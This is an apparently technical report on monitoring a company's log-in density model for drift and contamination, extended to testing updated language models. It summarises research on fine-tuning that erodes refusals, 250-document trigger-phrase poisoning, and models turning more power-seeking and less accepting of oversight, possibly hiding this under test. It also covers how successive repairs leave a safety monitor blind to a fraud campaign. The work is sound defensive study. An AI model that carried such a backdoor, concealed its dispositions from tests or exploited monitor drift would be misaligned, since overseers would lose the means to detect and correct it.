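Detecting a change is easier than finding its cause. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, show that a stream has drift exactly when its data and time are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing when an event happened helps to predict what it was. For any stream, a suitable test of independence between events and their timestamps is therefore more likely, with enough data, to raise an alarm when there is drift than when there is none.

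No fixed number of events is enough to detect drift in every stream. One drift may show up in 100 events, while another needs more than 10,000. Halving the size of a change in an average roughly quadruples the number of events needed to detect it. Hinder and colleagues therefore concentrate on limiting false alarms and accept that a detector will miss some small changes.

Detectors that monitor a model's loss, including those that look for falling probabilities from a density model, lack this general validity. If staff switched from one file to another to which the model assigned the same probability, their behaviour would change but the log loss would not.

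Some harmful changes don't alter the events a monitor sees. Suppose a contractor's permission to read payroll files ends on Friday, but the contractor keeps reading them exactly as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that no monitor of the events can detect such a change, because if the events keep the same distribution, so does any statistic calculated from them. In its tests, changes of this kind moved none of the monitored measures. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports a detection rate of 0% in all five monitoring periods of a similar test. Both tests changed the outcomes but not the inputs, so these results follow from the design. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a related limit for models that rank company shares. If only the relation between inputs and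 outcomes changes, no summary of the model's predicted errors can detect the change better than chance.

When a detector does react, its result depends on which periods it compares. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates this with an average that rises steadily. If it rises from 0 to 10 over 100 days, comparing the first 50 days with the last 50 shows a difference of only about 5. If a server move on Monday and an intrusion on Thursday fall in the same week, a weekly comparison combines them into one change.

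Gower-Winter and colleagues also warn against treating better predictions as proof that a detector found real drift. On one electricity dataset, retraining a simple classifier whenever a detector signalled drift raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4%. Always predicting the previous label was 84.8% accurate, so the gain may have come simply from using recent data. For the company, a lower log loss after retraining is equally weak evidence that the change was harmless, because the loss also falls when the model learns an intruder's routine.

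### Correcting the threshold for unknown contamination

A company that cannot tell harmless change from contamination can still control false alarms if it accepts a lower detection rate. Balachandran's threshold correction, described earlier, uses a limit on contamination that can be estimated from the stream. The following example uses 4,000 recent events, a false-alarm target α of 10% and an error probability η of 5%.

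The program first computes a conformal p-value for each event against the old reserve. If all events were ordinary and behaviour had not changed, about half of the p-values, or 2,000, would be above λ = 0.5. Unwanted events mostly have small p-values. If only 1,800 are above 0.5, that suggests 3,600 ordinary events and 10% contamination. The raw estimate is

1 − (number of p-values above λ) / (n(1 − λ))

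where n is the number of events. The program then adds a margin for sampling error:

√(ln(2/η) / 2n) / (1 − λ) = 0.0215 / 0.5 = 0.043

This gives an upper limit of 14.3%, so at least 85.7% of events should be ordinary, and the alarm may flag at most a tenth of that share, or 8.57% of all events. The program subtracts another 2.17 percentage points because 4,000 events give only an approximate picture of the score distribution. The threshold is therefore at the quantile

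1 − 0.10 × (1 − 0.143) + 0.0217 = 0.936

or the 93.6th percentile, and the alarm flags about 256 of the 4,000 events.

Drift can make this estimate wrong, but often in the safe direction. If ordinary events have become more unusual relative to the old reserve, fewer of them have p-values above 0.5, so the program overestimates contamination and sets a stricter threshold. The estimate can be too low if many unwanted events look ordinary. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 events are unwanted and 40 of those have p-values above 0.5. Without drift, about 1,940 p-values would be above 0.5, which gives a raw estimate of 3% instead of the true 5%. For the guarantee to hold, drift must have moved the p-values of at least 40 ordinary events from above 0.5 to below it. The company cannot check this without labels.

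Underestimating contamination does limited damage when contamination is rare. With 5% contamination, even an estimate of zero would raise the false-alarm rate from 10% to at most about 10.5%, because nearly all events are ordinary. With 50% contamination, the rate could reach 20%. A company that would rather not rely on the estimate can go back to a limit set by policy.

The average false-alarm rate of 4.2% reported earlier, and the finding that the method keeps about two thirds of the detection possible with known ordinary data, come from 1,695 runs of this estimated version. In these runs, contamination was at most 10% and drift had pushed the old threshold's false-alarm rate to at least 12%. The corrected rate never exceeded 7.5%. The median share of detection kept was 81% at 1% contamination, 75% at 5% and 54% at 10%. The figures for 5% and 10% are slightly above the theorem's ceilings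 of 69% and 53%, which is possible because the test outliers were not perfect imitations.

The guarantee also assumes that the events in the window are independent, but events in behaviour logs come in bursts. Balachandran gives a worst-case version for bursts. With 4,000 events in bursts of up to 100, it raises the second margin from about 2 percentage points to about 40, so an alarm with a 10% target would never go off. The ordinary version still worked in the 840 bursty test runs, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.1%, but no proof covers those runs.

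In the earlier example, one day's events were too few for the company's 1% target. The margin √(ln 40 / 2n) falls below 0.01 only after more than 18,400 events, or nearly two days of data. Before then, the alarm cannot flag anything, even if the estimated contamination is zero.

The correction also leaves open whether the model should train on the new events, since it sets the same threshold in both worlds.

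### Estimating harm without labels

Other methods test whether a change has made the model's predictions worse, regardless of its cause. Even a large change can be harmless by this measure. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) counts a change as harmful only if accuracy on 1,280 examples falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, a drop too large to attribute to chance. In one of its tests, which used 1994 census data, a model that predicted income from examples of men was 9.5 points more accurate on women than on men.

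That definition needs labels, which a deployed system may not have. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model, trained on past labelled data to predict the first model's errors. The method sets a cut-off that separates likely large errors from small ones, and raises an alarm when the share of events with predicted errors above it rises clearly beyond its original level.

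The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of events the second model wrongly marks as large errors does not grow after release. A move to a new document server could break this assumption, because the second model might mark all the new file paths as large errors even if the first model handled them well.

The second model does not have to be very accurate. In tests of income predictors trained on 2014 data from one US state and applied to other states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Directly averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful changes, and 19% of those alarms were false.

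*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between versions of a classifier instead. The method draws many plausible versions of the classifier's last layer and records how often each one's predictions differ from the main model's. It repeats this on new data and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement rate is higher than nearly all the rates measured before release. Disagreement indicates harm only under assumptions about how the inputs and correct labels have changed. It also stays low if every version makes the same mistake.

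These methods define harm as prediction error, which is the wrong measure for a density model that has learned from an intruder, because learning the payroll copying reduces the model's error. To use Amoukou and colleagues' method, the company would have to count a missed intrusion as an error and train the second model on intrusions analysts had already labelled. A new kind of intrusion might not resemble any of those examples.

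### What breaks the tie

The company needs information that would differ between the two worlds. There are several sources, and they answer different questions.

**Outside records can explain a particular change.** If the payroll clerk requested a nightly backup and a manager approved it, the 20 copies have a legitimate explanation. The record should be in a system that the clerk's account cannot edit, since an intruder using that account could otherwise forge it. A missing record does not prove an intrusion, because staff sometimes make legitimate changes without reporting them.

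**A limit on contamination can rule out some explanations.** In the two-world example, the share of events above the old threshold rose from 10% to 14.5%. If the company is confident that at most 1% of events are unwanted, then at least 13.6% of ordinary events must now exceed the threshold, so ordinary behaviour has changed. This conclusion is only as reliable as the reason for choosing 1%, and the limit does not identify which events are unwanted.

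**The company can check whether the alarm still works by planting test events.** It can write harmless imitations of known attacks, score them with the current model and keep them out of training. If the alarm catches all of 29 independently varied examples, its detection rate for that kind of attack is above 90% with 95% confidence, because a detector with a 90% rate would catch all 29 only 4.7% of the time. The test can't establish whether the clerk's copying is legitimate, but if the model has learned to score such copying as normal, planted copies will raise no alarm, and the company will know that it can no longer rely on the alarm for that pattern.

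**Reviewing samples provides the missing labels.** An analyst can call the clerk to find out whether a change is harmless or contamination. Reviewing randomly chosen events also lets the company estimate how much of the stream is contaminated.

With regular reviews, the company can monitor that share continuously. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a method that raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since release exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a chosen tolerance. The method limits false alarms however often the company checks, and it doesn't assume a particular kind of change. To track the contaminated share, the company can set the error to 1 for each reviewed event that is unwanted and 0 for the others.

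Because reviews are expensive, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with a program's guesses for the remaining events, and uses the labels to correct the guesses. Suppose the program marks 0.8% of all events as unwanted, but its figure for the reviewed events is 0.2 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 0.6%. The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the guesses are inaccurate, but accurate guesses help the method detect a harmful change sooner.

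### How many events to review

Suppose analysts review 300 randomly chosen events and find none that are unwanted. If 1% of all events were unwanted, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the unwanted share is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the share is below some other small value, the number of clean reviews needed is about 3 divided by that value.

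| To show that the unwanted share is below | Clean random reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A share just below 1% could still mean almost 100 unwanted events a day. The payroll intruder's 20 copies are only 0.2% of the company's events, and a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 55% of the time. A clean sample of 300 shows that the share is below 1% only if analysts recognise every unwanted event they see. If they recognise half, it shows only that the share is below 2%. A single payroll copy may look normal on its own, so analysts should also see the rest of the session.

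To catch rare harms, the company should sample more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose 120 of the day's 10,000 events happen between two and three in the morning, and 20 of those are the intruder's. A random sample of 20 events from that hour would miss the intruder about 2% of the time. The company could also review the events whose probability has risen most relative to the frozen snapshot.

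The company learns little about the rest of the stream from a clean targeted sample, so some reviews should still be random. It can combine targeted and random reviews by weighting the results. If analysts review 20 of the day's 120 night-time events and 280 of the other 9,880, each night-time event in the sample represents 6 events and each of the others represents about 35. If they find three unwanted events at night and none at other times, the estimate is 18 for the day, close to the true 20. Without weights, the estimate would be 1% of all events, or 100 a day, which is five times the true number.

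## Testing what an updated language model has absorbed

The company can see what was in the stream by reviewing events, but finding out what the model learned from it requires testing the updated model. Most research on such tests concerns language models, which are density models over text.

Such a model refuses certain requests by giving the words of a refusal a high probability after them. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, then use far fewer examples to teach it to decline harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 examples for this, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded harmful. Later training on other material can lower the probability of those refusals, just as months of ordinary log-ins can lower the probability of the December book-closing.

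Language models mostly change in separate updates. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from about January 2026, reported that the weights of leading models stay fixed after release and that their apparent memory comes from notes in a separate database. Developers replace models with newer versions, and businesses train models further on their own data. Datawizz (2026) sells a service that turns a customer's production records into training data and checks each update against current traffic before release.

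### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured the effect on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies, then on 10,000 more ordinary instructions with no safety content. Before and after this second stage, they gave each model 520 harmful requests, and another language model scored each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The table shows the share of answers that scored 3 or more.

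| Model | Safe replies used in training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanations of the harm | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Explanations of the harm | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Explanations of the harm | 35.1% | 60.6% |

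Every model ended up safer with explanations than with fixed refusals, but part of that advantage existed from the start. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful share rose more with explanations (30 points) than with fixed refusals (26 points).

A model that tests well straight after safety training may not stay safe. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. One version of Mistral then gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of the requests, but this rose to 75% after training on 10,000 ordinary instructions. Training on material far removed from anything harmful can also weaken safety. After training on 7,473 school maths problems, Llama-3-8B refused 16% of harmful requests, down from 61%, with fixed refusals, and 34%, down from 68%, with explanations.

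Between 1,000 and 10,000 further training examples, the harm score changed little at first, rose fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off. A small first update could therefore look safe even if a somewhat larger one would not be. The levelling off is not very reassuring, because the high figures in the table come from training on 10,000 examples.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fragility to formulaic refusals. Half of the replies one Llama model gave to harmful requests began with the same few words. In their tests, models learned a fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, as quickly as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence. A reply that has little to do with the request, and that the original model would rarely have produced, may be easy to learn and equally easy to overwrite. The evidence for this is moderate, since the correlation between how improbable the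 replies were under the original model and how much harm later increased was only 0.28 across all their settings.

The choice of harmless training examples also affects how often an updated model complies with harmful requests. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples picked in several ways from a harmless set of 15,000. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 3.2% before this training to 15.1% with the largest-gradient examples, which change the model's weights most, 9.8% with random examples, and 4.9% with examples near the median gradient.

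Many of the large-gradient examples called for very short answers where the model would have written a long one. Training on them left the model's output probabilities closer to those of the original model, which had no safety training. This fits the idea that further training lets older behaviour return, but does not prove it. Leaving out large gradients resembles van Erven and colleagues' method for ignoring outliers, and it has a similar drawback for the company, because the December book-closing may also produce large gradients and so be left out.

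### Losses add up over successive updates

Operators usually update a model more than once. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five fields in turn, with 5,000 examples from each. Their safety score averages the percentages for refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and avoiding bias.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
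| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples in each batch | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor first finds the directions of change in the weights that most affect the model's probabilities on a set of safety examples. About eight directions per layer account for most of this effect. During each update, the program removes most of the movement along these directions. It also penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the safety examples. If the refusal rate on 200 separate requests falls more than 5% below its original level, the program trains the model on the safety examples again.

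Even so, the score fell by about two points per update, and by almost ten points over five updates. Someone who compared each version only with the one before could easily mistake each drop for noise.

The exact scores need caution. Even with perfect scores on the other two parts, a starting average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74%, which looks high for this model. Losing every refusal would lower the average by at most 33 points, to about 58, so a final score of 24.9 means that truthfulness, bias or both also worsened a lot, but the average does not show which.

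### Remedies for forgetting

Alssum and colleagues treated lost refusals as forgetting and tested several remedies. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then trained it on maths problems, film-review sentiment or code. In some runs they replaced part of the new data with harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer after the maths training. A dash means they did not test the combination.

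| Method | Harmless data only | 10% harmful examples | 30% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights (EWC) | 44.8% | – | – |
| Removing the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 16.6% | – |
| Matching the old model's internal activations on the new data | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% |
| Matching the old model's outputs on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% |

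EWC did poorly here, as it had on network traffic in Marasco and colleagues' tests. Matching internal activations worked until 20% of the data was harmful, when the unsafe share jumped to 56%. Its results at 10% need checking because the reported unsafe shares are identical to those for harmless data on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error.

The most reliable method, dark experience replay, stores safety examples with the old model's scores for every possible next token. Later training penalises any departure from those scores. The method needed only 250 stored examples for the maths task, and even with 50, the unsafe share was only 3.5% when 10% of the data was harmful. However, it made the model too cautious. The model refused 14% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

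This method suits a density model because it preserves a whole set of probabilities instead of a single right answer. The company could store the frozen snapshot's probabilities for a few hundred cleared histories, including some from the book-closing, and penalise changes to those probabilities. The histories would have to be separate from the frozen reserve.

### Supervised training and plain text prediction

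All the experiments above used supervised fine-tuning or learning from preferred answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains on requests paired with answers that someone has selected, and it minimises −log p(answer | request). A density model also minimises a log loss, but it learns from whatever data arrives. The size of the drops in safety may therefore not carry over to a model that trains on a raw stream.

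There is little evidence on how plain next-token training affects a model after safety training. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that brief self-supervised updates during use weakened refusals in several smaller open models but hardly affected two larger ones.

### A small number of planted documents

The October 2025 paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives more direct evidence on how plain text prediction absorbs planted material. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added documents to this text that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless output.

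Training on 250 planted documents taught models of every size to produce nonsense after the phrase, but 100 documents did not reliably do so. The number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the training text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of that text.

A safeguard that limits each source to a fixed share of the training data therefore becomes weaker as the dataset grows. At 20 copies a night, the payroll intruder would supply 250 events in 13 nights. Nobody has shown that the figure of 250 applies to log-in records, and producing nonsense is a simple behaviour to learn. But the company should still cap both the number of events it accepts from each source and that source's share of the data.

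A hidden trigger is hard to find by routine testing. A model that has one can behave normally on all text without the trigger, so its average log loss and its answers to standard questions may hardly change.

Adding clean data may not always help, because clean examples that contrast with the poisoned ones could teach the model when not to show the behaviour, and so tie that behaviour more closely to the trigger. The company should therefore test a model trained on the full mixture it intends to use, since a suspicious batch that looks harmless in a separate trial may cause harm when combined with the other data.

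### Checking for memorised private data

An updated model may also memorise details that it should not reveal, such as an employee's account number. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, test for this by planting random strings in the training data. After training, they compare the probability of the planted string with those of all the other strings they could have planted. Their measure is called exposure:

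exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

where rank 1 is the most probable.

For example, the company could add a fictitious file name that ends in six random digits, which allows a million possibilities. If the updated model gives the planted number the highest probability, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If the model has learned nothing about the number, every rank is equally likely, so the exposure has an even chance of being below 1 bit and about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 10 bits.

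Like the conformal p-value, exposure depends on a rank, but here a high rank suggests that the model has memorised the string.

The company could plant some strings once and others 5 or 25 times to learn how many repetitions it takes for its model to memorise one. It should use several strings at each repetition count, because a single string may rank high by chance. Low exposure for the planted strings would not prove that all real records are safe, since a real account number may occur more often or in a more distinctive context.

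### An instrument with a known precision

Most tests of a model's behaviour lack the known scale that exposure has. If the share of unsafe answers rises from 2% to 4% after an update, the update may have changed the model, or its answers may have varied by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this problem. "Calibrated" here means, as in a laboratory, that the tester knows how precise the instrument is. "Disposition" means a model's stable tendency to act in certain ways.

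The test covers three tendencies separately. Thirty questions ask whether the model would take more access or resources than its task needs, and 30 ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six wordings. Another 35 items are plainly harmful requests. A separate language model classifies each answer as aligned or not.

Kaplan first measured the noise by asking each version of a model every question twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, but the measured difference on self-interest was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, as expected by chance. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest, so adding questions would improve the test more than a better classifier.

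The classifier's mistakes also matter less in a before-and-after comparison than in a single measurement, because any it makes both before and after the update largely cancel. It would still miss a change confined to behaviour it can't recognise.

To check that the test could detect real change, Kaplan further trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training can alter behaviour. Training on correct medical answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

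### What the test can detect

Kaplan defines the detection limit as the smallest change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. The table gives the limits, in percentage points, for comparisons that showed little or no change.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
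|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11–15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 22–23 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 20–21 |

Halving the smallest change a test can detect takes four times as many questions. With 35 harmful requests, a 10-point drop in the refusal rate would usually go unnoticed. Rare behaviour is harder to measure, because distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version of the model, and answers to different wordings of the same question are not independent.

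For the same reason, a finding of no change means little unless researchers also state how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan reports this as a range around zero. For one version of Qwen that showed no detectable change in self-interest, the range was 3 points either way.

These limits leave out some sources of error, including differences between servers. Readings of the same model on different servers varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest change the test could otherwise detect. An operator should therefore run both versions on the same server.

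### Why one overall score hid the change

In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven tendencies together. Training Qwen entirely on harmful medical advice lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points and the oversight score by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. Anyone looking only at the overall score would have missed these changes, because it fell by just 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4.

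A tendency chosen because it changed most in one test is likely to change less in the next. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the main experiment. Self-interest fell by 12 points (interval 8 to 17), a smaller but still clear effect.

Whether Qwen worked through a problem in writing before replying also made a large difference. An operator can switch this step off to save time and money. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest.

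| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, the same model weights seemed unchanged with reasoning on, but were 30 points less aligned with reasoning off. In a separate run, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. An operator should test a model in every setting that users can reach, because a model that passes in one may fail in another.

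Measurements inside the network showed the change even when the model's answers did not. At 75% harmful data, a reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. But training on correct advice also moved this reading, about twice as far as the additional movement from harmful content. The reading can therefore show that a model has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Checking whether a frozen snapshot still fits the data stream has the same limitation.

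These results come from two small models trained on deliberately harmful data, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions. The questions also looked like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, since answers to the most test-like questions changed no more or less than answers to the others, but this does not rule out deliberate concealment by the models.

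### Using the same procedure on a log-in model

The company can measure the noise in its own test in a similar way, by training two copies of the model on the same data with different random starting points. The difference between their results shows how much can change through training alone. Repeating the test on one copy would reveal no noise, because a log-in model gives the same probability every time it scores the same history.

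To test the effect of known amounts of imitation data, the operator can train extra copies of the model on identical data plus 0, 20, 100 or 500 imitation payroll events, and never put these copies into service. It then measures how often each copy's alarm catches imitations that the copy has not trained on. It should report results for payroll, source-code and administrator events separately, because an average could hide a large drop in detection in one group.

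The number of test examples determines the smallest change in the catch rate that a test can reliably detect. If the alarm normally catches 90% of payroll imitations, and each version is tested on its own 100 independent examples, that change is about 12 percentage points. With 1,600 examples per version, it is about 3. Testing both versions on the same examples usually makes smaller changes detectable, because differences between the examples then largely cancel.

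The company should also record the probability of each test event. If an update raises the probability of a payroll copy from 0.0001 to just below the alarm threshold, the detection rate will still be perfect, but a little more training could push the probability above the threshold and stop the alarm from going off.

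## Approving, reversing and documenting updates

Tests protect the company only if someone can still refuse the update, so the company should treat each update as a software release. It trains a copy of the live model as the candidate, has both models score the same events for a day, and acts only on the live model's alarms. It then tests the candidate on events not used for training, recalibration or setting the threshold. The company puts the candidate into service only if every result falls within limits it wrote down before training began. If it chose the limits after seeing the results, it could easily excuse a near miss.

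### A maintenance loop tested from alarm to decision

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a procedure of this kind on safety classifiers, which read each request to a language model together with the reply and label the pair safe or unsafe. Their system leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two small linear models that read its internal state. One estimates how likely a "safe" label is to conflict with the operator's written policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" labels. The system reverses any label that is more likely wrong than right.

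The system uses the same estimates, without outside labels, to decide when to raise an alarm. It counts the labels with an estimated chance of being right below 50% and those below 95%, and raises the alarm if either count stays above its normal rate. The operator then audits 300 items sampled to match the current traffic mix. In the experiments, a language model applying the policy supplied the correct labels. Half of the audited items train new versions of the two linear models, and the other half calibrate them.

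The operator then runs the acceptance test on 300 more labelled items that have not been used in any fit. The candidate passes if the share of unsafe items it catches is at most 5 percentage points lower than the system's was before the drift, and the share of safe items it wrongly blocks is at most 5 points higher. If it fails, the operator adds another 300 audited items and tries again, up to four attempts in total. If all four fail, the operator retrains the classifier itself.

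Sandoval and Topcu ran this loop on recorded traffic labelled by the classifier Llama-Guard-3. They injected ten categories of harm that the linear models had not seen, with ten runs of each. In a separate detection test, the share of injected items rose slowly from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 streams with nothing injected. At the log-in company, 11.5% would be 1,150 events a day, so the payroll intruder's 20 copies would be much harder to detect.

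Of the 100 episodes, 79 ended with an accepted repair, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. When the researchers let the audits grow until the data ran out, 87 episodes ended in a repair.

The share of unsafe items caught rose in 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The test was imprecise, because its standard error for that share was 3 to 7 points and the tolerance was only 5. In one episode, thirteen audits failed to produce an acceptable candidate on a test with only 47 unsafe items, where each item changed the result by 2.1 points. When the researchers later refitted the linear models and tested them on 2,820 items, the system passed without any retraining of the classifier.

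Retraining the classifier in that episode raised the share of unsafe items it caught by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs the classifier blocked too many safe ones. After the researchers refitted the linear models to the retrained classifier, all five versions passed on the larger test. An operator should therefore approve the model and everything fitted to its outputs together.

These experiments simulated drift by injecting one category at a time, and they ran the full loop on only one classifier and one dataset. Real drift could be harder to detect or repair.

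### What changes for a density model

Sandoval and Topcu's audit reproduces the current traffic mix, including the attack. That suits a classifier, which gets a label for each audited item, but a density model trained on the same mix would learn the attack because it has no labels to correct it. The company should use the current mix only to measure false alarms and coverage, and keep training on cleared events. The company also has to plant imitation attacks, because a random audit would contain too few payroll copies to estimate a detection rate.

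The alarm is harder to copy to a density model. The two linear models learn from examples labelled under the operator's policy, so their estimates concern right and wrong labels. A density model's score reflects only how improbable an event is, so the company also has to monitor the frozen snapshot.

The company can still make the repairs in the same order, first refitting the threshold, then recalibrating the probabilities, and retraining the weights only if neither is enough. But if the live model has already learned the payroll copying as normal behaviour, a new threshold won't help, and the company has to go back to an earlier version.

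### One approval at the company

Suppose the company updates its model once a month. Its frozen snapshot gives another night-time payroll copy a probability of 0.0001, and the alarm flags events below 0.005. The company trains a candidate and uses the frozen reserve to set the candidate's threshold, which is again 0.005. The company then scores 10,000 new events and 400 independently varied imitations of payroll copying.

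| Check | Limit set before training | Candidate's result |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Below 1.5%, with 95% confidence | 1.08%, with a range of 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Imitations caught | Above 90%, with 95% confidence | 372 of 400, or 93% |
| Coverage of the 90% lists | Between 89% and 91% | 89.7% |
| Average distance from the snapshot | At most 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a further payroll copy, relative to the snapshot | At most 10 times | 20 times |

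Analysts get the first figure by reviewing only the 108 events that the candidate flagged, all of which they find harmless. In the second row, 93% is just high enough, because catching that share of 400 imitations shows that the true rate is above about 90.5%. If the candidate had caught 365, or 91%, the company could not have ruled out a rate below 90%.

The average distance compares the two models' predictions after the same histories. For each history, the program computes

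Σ p · log(p/q)

over all possible next events, where p is the snapshot's probability and q the candidate's. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly.

The candidate passes the first four checks and fails the last. It gives a further payroll copy a probability of 0.002, which is still below the alarm threshold, so the alarm catches most imitations. If 0.2% of the histories end with a night-time payroll access, the higher probability adds only about 0.000003 to the average distance.

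The company rejects the candidate and searches its training data. Analysts find 40 payroll copies from two nights when the admission program failed. After they remove the copies and retrain, the probability is 1.2 times the snapshot's, and the new candidate passes every check.

Each further attempt gives an unacceptable candidate another chance to pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing one test, its chance of passing at least one of four independent tests is about 19%. The company should limit the number of attempts and use new test events each time.

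### When small approved steps add up

Suppose the company compared each candidate only with the live model, and allowed the payroll probability to double at most at each update. After four updates it could be 0.0016, or 16 times the snapshot's value. After six it could be 0.0064 without any single update having broken the rule. That is above the alarm threshold, so the alarm would no longer flag the copies.

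Sandoval and Topcu's loop has a similar weakness when campaigns run one after another. After each accepted repair, the repaired system's test result becomes the standard for the next one, so with a tolerance of 5 points, four accepted repairs in a row could lower the share of unsafe items caught by 20 points.

Five such sequences produced twelve accepted repairs. After each repair, the latest attack was added to the traffic that the monitor treats as normal. By the end of the longest sequence, 54% of that reference traffic came from attack categories, and the next campaign, which involved fraud, raised no alarm. Another sequence ended the same way after three repairs. Without an alarm there is no audit, so the operator would have no labels to show whether the campaign was harmful.

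The company should therefore compare each candidate with both the live model and the frozen snapshot. It will sometimes have to replace the snapshot, for example after moving to a new document server. A person should approve each replacement. The limits for sensitive events such as payroll copying should still be based on the original snapshot, because otherwise each replacement would allow another tenfold rise.

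### Going back to an earlier version

To reverse an update quickly, the company has to store each complete version, including its weights, alarm threshold, recalibration and input scaling. It should also keep a list of the events each version trained on, so that it can trace a fault to its source.

The team running the model can decide in advance when to reverse an update. Suppose the team plants 20 new imitation attacks a day and restores the previous version if the alarm misses six or more. An alarm that still catches 93% of attacks would miss that many by chance on about 0.2% of days, or less than once a year. If the detection rate fell to 60%, the alarm would miss six or more on 87% of days.

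A rise in false alarms is a weaker reason to restore the previous version, which may raise even more if staff have moved to a new document server. The company can check by running the previous version in the background for a few weeks after each update. If both versions flag the same new file paths, the update didn't cause the problem.

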